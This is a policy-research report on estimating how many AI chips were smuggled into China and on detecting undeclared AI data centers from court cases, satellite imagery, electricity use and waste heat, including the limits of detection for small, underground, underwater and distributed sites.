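*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. This earlier estimate looks far lower than Epoch AI's 660,000 mostly because CNAS counted chips for one year, while Epoch AI counted H100 equivalents for two.

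Comparing each year separately is fairer. Epoch AI compared its results with the CNAS model for 2024 and with a ChinaTalk projection for 2025.

| Year | Unit | Earlier median | Epoch AI median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Chips | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| 2024 | H100e | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025 | Chips | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| 2025 | H100e | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |

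Epoch AI's estimate in H100e is 54 percent higher than the CNAS model's for both 2024 and 2025. For 2024, half of the difference comes from a higher chip count and half from assuming faster chips. Epoch AI thinks that about 83 percent of the chips smuggled that year were H100s or H200s, compared with 67 percent in the CNAS model, which includes more of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, whose B200 chip counts as more than two H100e. The evidence supports this assumption. The Financial Times found that B200s were the most widely available chips on the black market, and the Supermicro indictment describes diversions of B200s from April 2025.

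CNAS modeled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers outside China. In the other, a real cloud company acts as a front, buying chips in bulk and sending some of them on to China. CNAS's range for 2024 is much wider than Epoch AI's, partly because of how the two models treat sellers. CNAS drew one average volume and applied it to every seller, so in a given run of the model all the sellers might be tiny or all might be huge. Epoch AI let sellers differ within a run, so large and small ones partly offset each other in the total.

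CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers gave their stock, server listings averaged around 1,200 chips and card listings around 400, which implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. This is close to the model's median, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers could have been advertising the same chips, and some could have been advertising chips they expected to get later.

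The published estimates generally agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because two of them draw on the third. ChinaTalk based its 2025 projection on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its numbers of sellers and sales per seller largely from CNAS. An error in the CNAS assumptions would affect all three estimates.

### How much smuggling comes to light

Analysts can calculate the total from the documented cases only if they know what share of smuggling those cases represent. The table shows the implied total for several shares, first with every allegation taken at face value and then with the discounted figure of 150,000 H100e.

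| Share that surfaced | Total from 282,000 H100e | Total from 150,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.4 million | 750,000 |
| 45 percent | 630,000 | 330,000 |
| 80 percent | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The court records are the same in every row. Epoch AI assumes that about 25 percent of smuggling has surfaced, not the 43 percent a reader might infer by dividing 282,000 by 660,000. It reaches a similar total because it first discounts the allegations.

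Nobody has measured what share of AI chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's estimate of 25 percent draws on research that puts the detection rate at 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. Epoch AI argues that chip smuggling resembles these crimes more than it resembles drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace earlier deals through the records. The comparison is reasonable, but the estimate still relies on data about other crimes, and Epoch AI's 90 percent range runs from 10 to 80 percent.

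The share caught also has to be measured in chips, not cases. Suppose one smuggling operation moves 100,000 chips and nine others move 1,000 each. If investigators catch only the big one, they catch 10 percent of the operations but 92 percent of the chips. If they catch only the nine small ones, they catch 90 percent of the operations but 8 percent of the chips.

Epoch AI's list is just as uneven. Without Supermicro and Megaspeed, an analyst who assumed that 25 percent of smuggling had surfaced would have estimated a total of about 110,000 H100e from the 28,000 documented. Adding the two cases multiplies the documented amount by ten, though the amount smuggled hasn't changed. When a big case becomes public, analysts should raise their estimate of the share that has surfaced as well as their documented total. If they keep the share at 25 percent, each new indictment adds four times its own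 size to the estimated total.

Investigators discover some smuggling schemes by chance. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, 74 of which allegedly reached China. Investigators found the scheme while working on a drug smuggling case, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. Chance discoveries like this are of little help in estimating how many similar schemes investigators missed.

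When ecologists can't count a fish population directly, they catch and mark some fish, release them, and catch a second batch. The share of the second batch that is already marked estimates the share of the population they caught the first time. Chips identified by prosecutors and by journalists could serve as the two batches. Suppose prosecutors identify 140,000 smuggled H100e and journalists independently identify 44,000 from the same period. If 22,000 are on both lists, prosecutors found half of what the journalists found, which suggests they found half of a total of 280,000. If only 11,000 are on both, the estimate is 560,000.

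The two figures are close to Epoch AI's values for the Supermicro case and the Financial Times investigation, but the periods differ and nobody outside has established the overlap. Serial numbers could reveal it. Even with the overlap known, the method would probably underestimate the total, because both groups can find big sellers more easily than small ones and would struggle to find chips that never pass through an open market.

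### Evidence from late 2026

More recent claims point to a larger total. According to Tom's Hardware, SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2026 that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had ended up in China, and said the US Commerce Department had reached a similar conclusion. SemiAnalysis didn't publish a chip count, but Tom's Hardware divided the 1.5 gigawatts by the power rating of a single chip and got 2.1 million H200s or 1.5 million B200s. These equal about 2.1 million and 3.4 million H100e, respectively.

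If SemiAnalysis instead meant the power of complete servers, which need nearly 1.3 kilowatts for each H100, the result would be about 1.2 million H100e. The estimate depends more on which power SemiAnalysis meant than on any disagreement over smuggling. The 3.4 million reading exceeds the official count of all China's AI computing for September 2026, which is 2.6 million H100e, so it is hard to accept unless that count leaves out most smuggled chips. SemiAnalysis's estimate also covers most of a year that Epoch AI's figure doesn't.

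Public records provide firmer evidence, but for far fewer chips. A Chinese company pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, according to Bloomberg reporting in The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Reporters entered the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and traced it to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer. Gigabyte then said it had shipped the Blackwell servers found in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*.

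The rack equals about 160 H100e. Another company at the site disclosed a Blackwell server and 32 servers with H200s, or 256 H200s at the usual eight per server. That company had also received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia in May 2025, which was described as storage equipment but had the customs code for computing servers. At the declared price of $264,108 per unit, the shipment contained about 42 units. Local media say the site was designed for as many as 800,000 servers. The loan filings cover only hardware used as collateral, so they give a minimum, and we can't tell from them how full the building is.

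C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, faced the same limit with trade and procurement records. It counted only chips that the records named explicitly. It found $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips that passed through Southeast Asia and India between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. At $25,000 each, that is about 540 chips, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median.

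Traces in Chinese AI models are even harder to turn into a count. Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, analyzed the published parameters of leading Chinese models and found signs that developers had trained them on Blackwell chips. The signs can identify the type of chip but not its location, and the developers may have rented the chips legally in a country such as Malaysia.

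### Megaspeed and the Ministry of State Security

The Megaspeed case matters most for the total because published claims about it differ widely. Epoch AI allowed for up to 50,000 chips. Tom's Hardware cited later reports of around 240,000 chips worth $7.5 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported that Megaspeed had helped move nearly $12 billion worth of chips to China between March 2024 and June 2025, according to Excélsior's Spanish-language article *Nvidia vigilará sus chips en el extranjero para evitar contrabando hacia China*.

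The larger claims would require Megaspeed to have diverted more hardware than it is known to have imported, which was worth at least $4.6 billion through November 2025. Either the company received much more hardware than trade records show, or the larger figures include orders that suppliers never delivered or chips that other companies bought. Internal records list $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware, according to a Reuters investigation in Dnews' *Αποκάλυψη Reuters* (in Greek), so large enough orders did exist. But Reuters found nothing in those records to show that the hardware reached China.

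US investigators noticed suspicious activity in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that June. Even so, more than $800 million in Nvidia hardware reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026, according to New York Times reporting cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*. The US government did not confirm the investigation until November 2026, when it also added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to Business Standard's *Explained*.

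The delay of about two years affects any estimate based on caught cases. Outside researchers can count only the cases that have become public, while the agencies may know of many more. The share of 2025 cases that are public will keep rising for years, even if nobody detects any more of them.

Chinese intelligence may also be helping the smugglers. In *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal*, a November 2026 New York Times investigation by Buckley and Barnes, current and former officials said that the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency, created a team that helps Chinese companies acquire advanced chips and smuggle them into the country. The officials, who spoke anonymously and came from governments outside China, said the campaign had been under way for at least two years. The article doesn't give a number of chips.

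If the account is right, the comparison with tax evasion is less convincing. Tax evaders don't usually have a spy agency's help, so the share of smuggling that surfaces could be well below 25 percent. The team's existence also suggests that part of the Chinese state knows about some of the smuggled chips, although the officials who compile the national totals may not.

### Trackers and Nvidia's replies

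US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some AI chip shipments that they considered high-risk, according to a Reuters report summarized in The Tech Portal's *US using hidden trackers in AI chip shipments to block illegal transfers* (2025). They put the devices in the packaging or inside servers from companies such as Dell and Supermicro. A tracker that turns up in China is strong evidence that its shipment was diverted there, and it can expose the people who handled the shipment.

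Data from the authorities' trackers is much weaker evidence of the total number of chips smuggled, because the authorities chose suspicious shipments to track. If 30 percent of those went to China, the rate for all exports could still be below 1 percent. Tracking a random sample would give a much better estimate. If officials tracked 300 randomly chosen shipments and none were diverted, they could be 95 percent confident that the diversion rate was below 1 percent. Nothing public indicates that they have done this. Resellers in China also know about the trackers and check for them, so a missing signal doesn't prove that a shipment wasn't diverted.

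Nvidia denied for years that smuggling was a serious problem. The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* reports that in 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion and argued that the servers were too large and heavy to smuggle. However, the Taiwanese indictment quotes a defendant asking for a driver with a forklift, which suggests a plan to move heavy equipment.

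By October 2026 Nvidia was arguing that the amount was small. After a security firm detected 32 B300 chips in the network of state-owned China Telecom, an Nvidia spokesperson called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and put diversion at less than half a percent "in recent court cases", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. The spokesperson didn't state the total behind that percentage but mentioned tens of millions of chips in approved countries. Epoch AI's 157,000 documented chips would be about half a percent of 30 million. Nvidia's percentage leaves out undetected smuggling and appears to use a worldwide total, so it can be roughly correct even if smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute.

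On December 3, 2026, Huang told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

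Three days earlier, Nvidia had said that it would require specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, software that checks the identity and location of their chips. TRT World's early article *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described software that estimates a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips, at most about half a percent of the tens of millions that Nvidia says are in use. According to TechCrunch reporting cited by Korea JoongAng Daily, it doesn't send data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled chips by itself.

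## Finding data centers in satellite images

A chip balance can suggest that a country has more AI chips than it has declared, but it doesn't show where they are. To find them, analysts search satellite images for the buildings that house them. They choose an area, recognize a possible data center, confirm what it is, estimate its capacity and watch it for changes. Since intelligence agencies keep almost all their results secret, the public evidence on how well the method works comes mostly from outside researchers using commercial images.

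### Choosing where to look

Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. At $15, imaging all 9.6 million square kilometers of China once would cost more than $140 million, and the cheapest images may not be sharp enough to identify equipment. A government could afford a search of that size, but outside researchers need a tip about where to look.

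Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the usual sources of tips as company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media. For example, a New York Times report alerted Epoch AI's researchers to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. The researchers searched images of Madison County for recently cleared land and matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio, they also found new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

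Permits can give a data center's exact address. In the United States, data centers normally need an air quality permit for their backup diesel generators, and many local governments post the applications online. An application lists the number and size of the generators, and sometimes includes the owner's name and the building plans.

Tips are harder to get in other countries. For *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) searched public sources on 193 countries and cataloged 775 data center projects outside the United States, but they could not identify an operator for 53 percent of the projects. They warn that some governments deliberately underreport their computing projects and that the gaps are especially large for China. An agency searching China would therefore need to rely more on its own leads, such as intercepts or shipping records.

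### Recognizing a data center

Epoch AI distinguishes modern AI data centers from warehouses and factories by looking for a combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. The cooling equipment usually appears as rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or beside the building. Backup generators stand in neat rows along the walls and have no fans. The substation, which connects the site to the grid, usually looks like a gray lot full of metal frames and transformers. A large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

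These features vary by country. Substations are often indoors in China, and they can be indoors in hot places such as the United Arab Emirates. Analysts need images with a resolution of 50 centimeters or better to identify the main features, and about 30 centimeters to count the small fans on some cooling units.

A building with all three features could still be an ordinary data center. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centers from others, and think analysts may even confuse data centers with other industrial buildings. They suggest cooling as the best clue, since AI chips give off more heat in the same space. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses this clue for a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Builders began clearing land for three zones at the same time, but only two later had enough cooling for AI work, so Epoch AI counts only those.

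### From fans to chips

Epoch AI estimates how much heat a cooling unit can remove from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. It fitted this model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The next step gives the IT power, which is the electricity that the computers can use:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lights.

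One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. Engineers count three gallons per minute as one ton of cooling, and one ton removes 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit implies about 212 MW.

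Most estimates are less accurate than that. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be between half and double what the model predicts, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. In practice, the model's results have fallen between 77 and 118 percent of the available reference values. Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. But it tuned the model on some of the same reference data, so errors at new sites could be larger.

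Misidentifying the equipment can cause a bigger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. That was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they might have missed a smaller error.

Additional sources narrow the range. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates, from 139 to 190 MW of total power per building, and settled on 147 MW. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the cooling equipment implied between 200 and 500 MW. The Federation of American Scientists' study narrowed that range because the local utility had published one substation's capacity, 150 MW, and a newer substation looked about the same size. The utility later confirmed that the newer one would also supply 150 MW.

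Epoch AI converts power to computing capacity by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. The type of chip matters greatly, as estimates for five sites show. Two of these estimates come from Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* and *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*.

| Site | Likely chips | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Nvidia Blackwell | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
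| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | Huawei Ascend 910C | 221 | 123,000 | 560 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, Hebei | Nvidia H20 | 169 | 32,000 | 190 |

The Horinger and Zhangbei data centers have almost the same power, but Horinger has 2.5 times the computing capacity. Smuggled chips make it even harder to estimate computing capacity from power. If a site that looked like Horinger held Blackwell chips and was as efficient as Colossus 2, it would have the computing capacity of 200,000 H100 equivalents instead of 81,000.

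Satellite images of a data center's roof don't show which type of chip is inside, so Epoch AI usually infers the type from what the owner is thought to have bought. The owner's identity may also be uncertain. For example, Epoch AI says that the chips at VNET Bayin Ulanqab are "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the company behind TikTok.

### Watching a site change

Large sites take long enough to build that analysts have many chances to photograph them. Stargate Abilene needs a few thousand construction workers and around two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The visible stages are land clearing, foundations, steel framing, roofing, wall panels, and finally cooling and power equipment. Before the roof covers them, the foundations can also show how many rows of servers the builders plan to install.

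At Horinger, land clearing began in October 2023, and Epoch AI judged the first building operational in June 2025 because some of its fans showed colored streaks. Satellites record different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves streaks. In March 2026, images showed water vapor above the first building's cooling towers but none above a newer building, which still had a crane over it, so Epoch AI didn't count the newer building until May. By August, three buildings were running.

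Moving fans show that a building is in use, but not how many of its racks are full. Epoch AI took the occupancy rate at Horinger, about 76 percent, from published reports, and used a local government announcement to estimate when the next building would open. A state that wanted to hide a site would not publish this information.

Images can also expose false claims by a site's owner. On April 21, 2025, Khazna, an Emirati data center company, said the steel structures of its 100 MW site in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' study found that the builders had not finished the foundations on April 3, and that part of the building still had no steel in August. Khazna had promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

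Photographs from an airplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis when the company had been offered permits for only 15. Satellite images could have shown the same thing. In both cases, however, the analysts already knew where the site was and what its owner had said about it.

### How much of the world's compute the inventory covers

Epoch AI's public inventory is the largest test of the method for AI data centers. In late November 2026 Epoch AI listed 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. Its estimate of their share of the world's AI compute has risen quickly:

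| Date | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | 15 percent |
| September 2026 | 44 percent |
| December 3, 2026 | 46 percent |

404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* gives the first figure, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives the second. The latest estimate of the inventory's share of the world's AI compute has a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent, which leaves 21 to 70 percent at sites the inventory doesn't list.

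Most of the compute missing from Epoch AI's inventory is probably not hidden. Epoch AI adds the largest sites first, concentrates on the United States and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. The share it covers has tripled in about a year, partly because its researchers kept adding sites, and could keep rising. But the gap is still too wide to rule out a hidden fraction of a few percent of the world total.

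The inventory also provides little information about small sites. Its average site has 157 MW of IT power, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the inventory may miss obscure data centers below 100 MW, which could add up to a significant amount of compute. A 100 MW site would hold about 48,000 H100e at Horinger's efficiency or 118,000 at Colossus 2's.

### Confirming a site and searching a country

Most published successes began with a tip and involved owners who weren't hiding. According to the Federation of American Scientists' study, satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. Even a site of 50 to 100 MW or more may look too generic to identify unless the analyst already knows its location. For example, a May 2024 image of the Ajman site, taken five months before Khazna announced the project, showed two fenced construction yards and some storage units, but nothing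 that suggested a data center. The study's author had previously worked on Epoch AI's inventory, so the two projects' evidence about which features to look for isn't fully independent.

Analysts searching a whole country also have to deal with false alarms. China had 633 large and hyperscale data centers in 2023, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). Suppose one more site secretly holds AI chips, and analysts have a test that recognizes AI data centers 90 percent of the time but also wrongly flags 10 percent of ordinary ones. They would expect to flag about 63 ordinary data centers, and any particular flagged site would have about a 1.4 percent chance of being the secret one.

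An agency could investigate 64 sites one by one, but the list would be far longer if the secret site might be in any industrial building. With a million buildings to screen, even a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent would produce 1,000 false alarms. Infrared images and electricity data can shorten the list, and a treaty could allow inspectors to visit the remaining sites.

### How detection weakens as sites shrink

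*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026), a paper from the Existential Risk Observatory, concludes that data centers of 10,000 H100e are still mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, but that below that size they get much harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings.

They argue that a data center can be recognized by its cooling equipment. A site of 10,000 H100e gives off about 10 MW of heat, and at that scale owners use cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, which only make economic sense above 5 to 10 MW. The computers would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A row of big cooling towers next to a small building is therefore unusual.

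| Site size | Power | Typical cooling | Data centers of at least this power, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plants | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Two of the counts come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. Koopmanschap and Barten inferred the middle count from those two.

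Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test by Joshua Clymer, who built a classifier to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to locate the limit precisely, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold depends on this one analysis. The test measured whether the classifier could recognize a data center, which is easier than finding one with undeclared AI chips.

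The threshold looks optimistic for a country-wide search because there are so many ordinary data centers. Pilz and Heim thought their count of 335 to 1,325 was probably too low because it lacked many Chinese and company-owned sites. China alone has 633 large data centers, which supports that view, although the Chinese category may not start at exactly 10 MW. Other buildings also look similar to data centers. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with an average capacity of 75 MW. The country also has nearly 6 million commercial buildings, and even 3 percent of the smaller ones amounts to more than 170,000 buildings with cooling towers. Analysts would have to rule out almost all of these by the size of the towers.

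A threshold in megawatts also allows more computing capacity as chips become more energy-efficient. A 10 MW site would hold about 1,900 H100e at Zhangbei's efficiency, 4,800 at Horinger's and 11,800 at Colossus 2's.

Some larger sites already lack the usual signs. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, but Epoch AI says it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. A building with 20,000 Trainium2 chips, each equivalent to about two-thirds of an H100, would have around 13,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

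Deliberate hiding makes detection less certain for sites of every size. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a site of 100,000 H100e would be difficult to conceal, but can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. For an upper limit, they estimate that around a million chips worldwide have no traceable owner, enough for a very large covert project. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding hidden sites because they have sharper images and other sources of information.

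### Shared, converted, underground and underwater sites

Customers in a shared data center use the same cooling equipment, so an image can give an estimate for the whole building but can't show which customers have AI chips. At a large declared AI site, undeclared chips could go unnoticed within the estimate's margin of error. If analysts estimate a site's power at 170 MW but could be off by a factor of 1.4, the true figure could be as high as 238 MW. At Horinger's efficiency, the extra 68 MW would support about 32,000 undeclared H100e. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that builders don't include hidden rooms in declared data centers. Inspectors would need access to the site to do this.

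Converting a factory skips the construction stages that are easiest to see from above, since the land is already clear and the building already has a roof. xAI set up Colossus in a former appliance factory. According to the Federation of American Scientists' study, the main building might not be recognizable on its own, but the substations, turbines and cooling equipment around it are. A smaller conversion would need less of this equipment, and a factory may already have some of it.

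Underground sites hide the building but still need power and a way to release heat. Scher and Thiergart note that agencies already have methods for detecting underground construction, including geophysical sensors, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that these sensors have to be near the suspected site. Agencies can therefore use them to help confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

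Underwater data centers are the hardest to see once they are running. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) studied whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100e under the sea. They found that neither optical nor radar satellites can detect a submerged site directly, and that its heat would usually disperse too much to stand out at the surface.

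Building and maintaining an underwater data center would be much easier to notice than the site itself. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables it would need. Repairs are an even bigger obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a system of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. Not every interruption needs a technician, but with current underwater designs, replacing a failed part means raising the whole capsule. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely choose an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building.

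### Training spread over several sites

Finding large sites is most useful if a covert project needs one. The 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP described earlier uses 3,250 H100s, so it fits in a single site well below 10,000 H100e. A site with 10,000 H100e could complete a run about three times larger in the same period. A much larger run would need more time, a larger, more visible site, or several sites working together.

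Training across several sites used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange large amounts of data. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while and then share a compressed summary of the changes. In April, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presented a Google DeepMind version that trains models across distant data centers over slower connections and copes better with hardware failures.

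Linking a few very large data centers does little to hide them from satellites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over about a dozen sites. Each would average more than 800 MW, far above any threshold discussed here. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) distinguishes this approach from training over the internet, which can use much smaller sites and is therefore harder to detect by satellite.

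The latest evidence suggests that training across sites connected by the internet works, but at a smaller scale than the leading developers use. Covenant-72B, a 2026 language model with 72 billion parameters, lost almost no quality from compressing the data that its sites exchanged. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) used such results to model larger runs and concluded that a well-funded developer could train large models on sites too small for satellites to find, although efficiency falls as the number of sites grows. The largest modeled runs are extrapolations, since nobody has published a training run of that size on small sites.

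The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman works, considers it highly unlikely that such a project could stay secret. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that it would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, some of whom would probably report it. But that estimate is based on a treaty that requires registration of any cluster above 16 H100e, a limit that satellites can't enforce. If satellites were the only means of detection and couldn't track sites below 10,000 H100e, a project of 100,000 H100e would need only about ten sites.

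More sites also mean more chances of discovery. If each site independently has a 10 percent chance of being found in a year, ten sites have a 35 percent chance of all going undetected, and a hundred sites have almost no chance. If the chance of discovery per site is only 1 percent, a hundred sites have a 37 percent chance of all going undetected. However, finding one site may not expose the others, and Rahman warns that a regulator might be unable to prove that the site was part of a larger training run.

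## Tracing electricity use and waste heat

An undeclared data center can look like any other building, but it still has to draw power and get rid of heat. Computers store almost no energy, so nearly all the electricity that enters the building leaves it as heat, in warm air, water vapor or warm water. A site that uses 100 MW must therefore release about 100 MW of heat. Analysts can look for either the power supply or the heat and use its size to estimate the number of chips.

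### From chips to megawatts and back

At full load, a data center needs:

Site power = H100e × IT power per H100e × PUE

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the site's total power divided by its IT power, so it accounts for cooling, lighting and electrical losses.

The H100 is rated at 700 watts, according to MUFG's *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026). Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies a chip's rating by 1.82 to cover the other server parts and the network, which gives 1.27 kilowatts (kW) for each H100. At that rate, 100,000 H100s need about 127 MW before cooling. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for other owners, so the whole site would need about 153 MW or 178 MW, depending on the owner.

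xAI's first Colossus site provides a rough check. By this method its 200,000 H100s and H200s need 255 MW of IT power. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, put the site's requirement at about 300 MW. That implies a PUE of 1.18, close to the lower of Epoch AI's two values.

Other chips need more or less power for the same computing capacity. The table applies ratios from Epoch AI's site estimates to a small and a large covert project.

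| Basis for the ratio | IT power per H100e (kW) | 10,000 H100e (MW) | 500,000 H100e (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 0.81 | 8 | 405 |
| Colossus 2 (Nvidia Blackwell) | 0.85 | 9 | 425 |
| H100 servers | 1.27 | 13 | 635 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon Trainium) | 1.27 | 13 | 635 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab (Ascend 910C) | 1.80 | 18 | 900 |
| Huawei Horinger (Ascend 910B and 910C) | 2.10 | 21 | 1,050 |
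| Alibaba Zhangbei (Nvidia H20) | 5.28 | 53 | 2,640 |

With Nvidia's H100 or Blackwell chips, 500,000 H100e need roughly 425 to 635 MW of IT power, or 510 to 890 MW including cooling. A project using only Huawei's chips would need more than twice as much power as one using Blackwells, which would make it easier to find. One using the H20, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export rules, would need six times as much as one using Blackwells. Most of these ratios are based on chip specifications, not measurements.

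The formula gives peak power, while electricity bills and fuel records show average use. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers typically consume 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average. To get from consumption to chips, the analyst has to divide by this load factor as well:

H100e = average site power ÷ load factor ÷ PUE ÷ IT power per H100e

Suppose a site uses 876 gigawatt-hours in a year, an average of 100 MW. The load factor implies a capacity of 125 to 167 MW, and the PUE reduces that to between 89 and 139 MW of IT power. The low figure supports 42,000 H100e at Horinger's ratio, and the high figure supports 163,000 at Colossus 2's. The type of chip accounts for more of this spread than the load factor and PUE combined.

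Electricity use is also a better indicator of how many chips a site has than of how much work they do. *From Chips to Grids*, from the European technology policy think tank interface, reports that utilization in clusters with many customers is often only 30 to 40 percent. Cooling, networking and power conversion continue to use energy when the chips are idle.

### Grid data, power lines and fuel

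Wasil and colleagues suggest getting grid data through espionage or measuring grid activity with dedicated devices. They note that economists already use electricity data to check official statistics, such as China's reported growth. But they warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

Analysts can add up a region's electricity supply and subtract every known use. As with the chip balance, a small error in a large total can be bigger than the hidden use they are looking for. If a region uses 5,000 MW on average and analysts know its ordinary consumption to within 3 percent, the error can be up to 150 MW, which is about as much as a site with 100,000 H100s uses.

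Following the power lines to a particular site avoids the subtraction. The size of a substation gives a rough upper limit on how much power the site can draw, but owners often contract for more than they use. The Federation of American Scientists also warns that a substation next to a data center may serve an unrelated neighbor.

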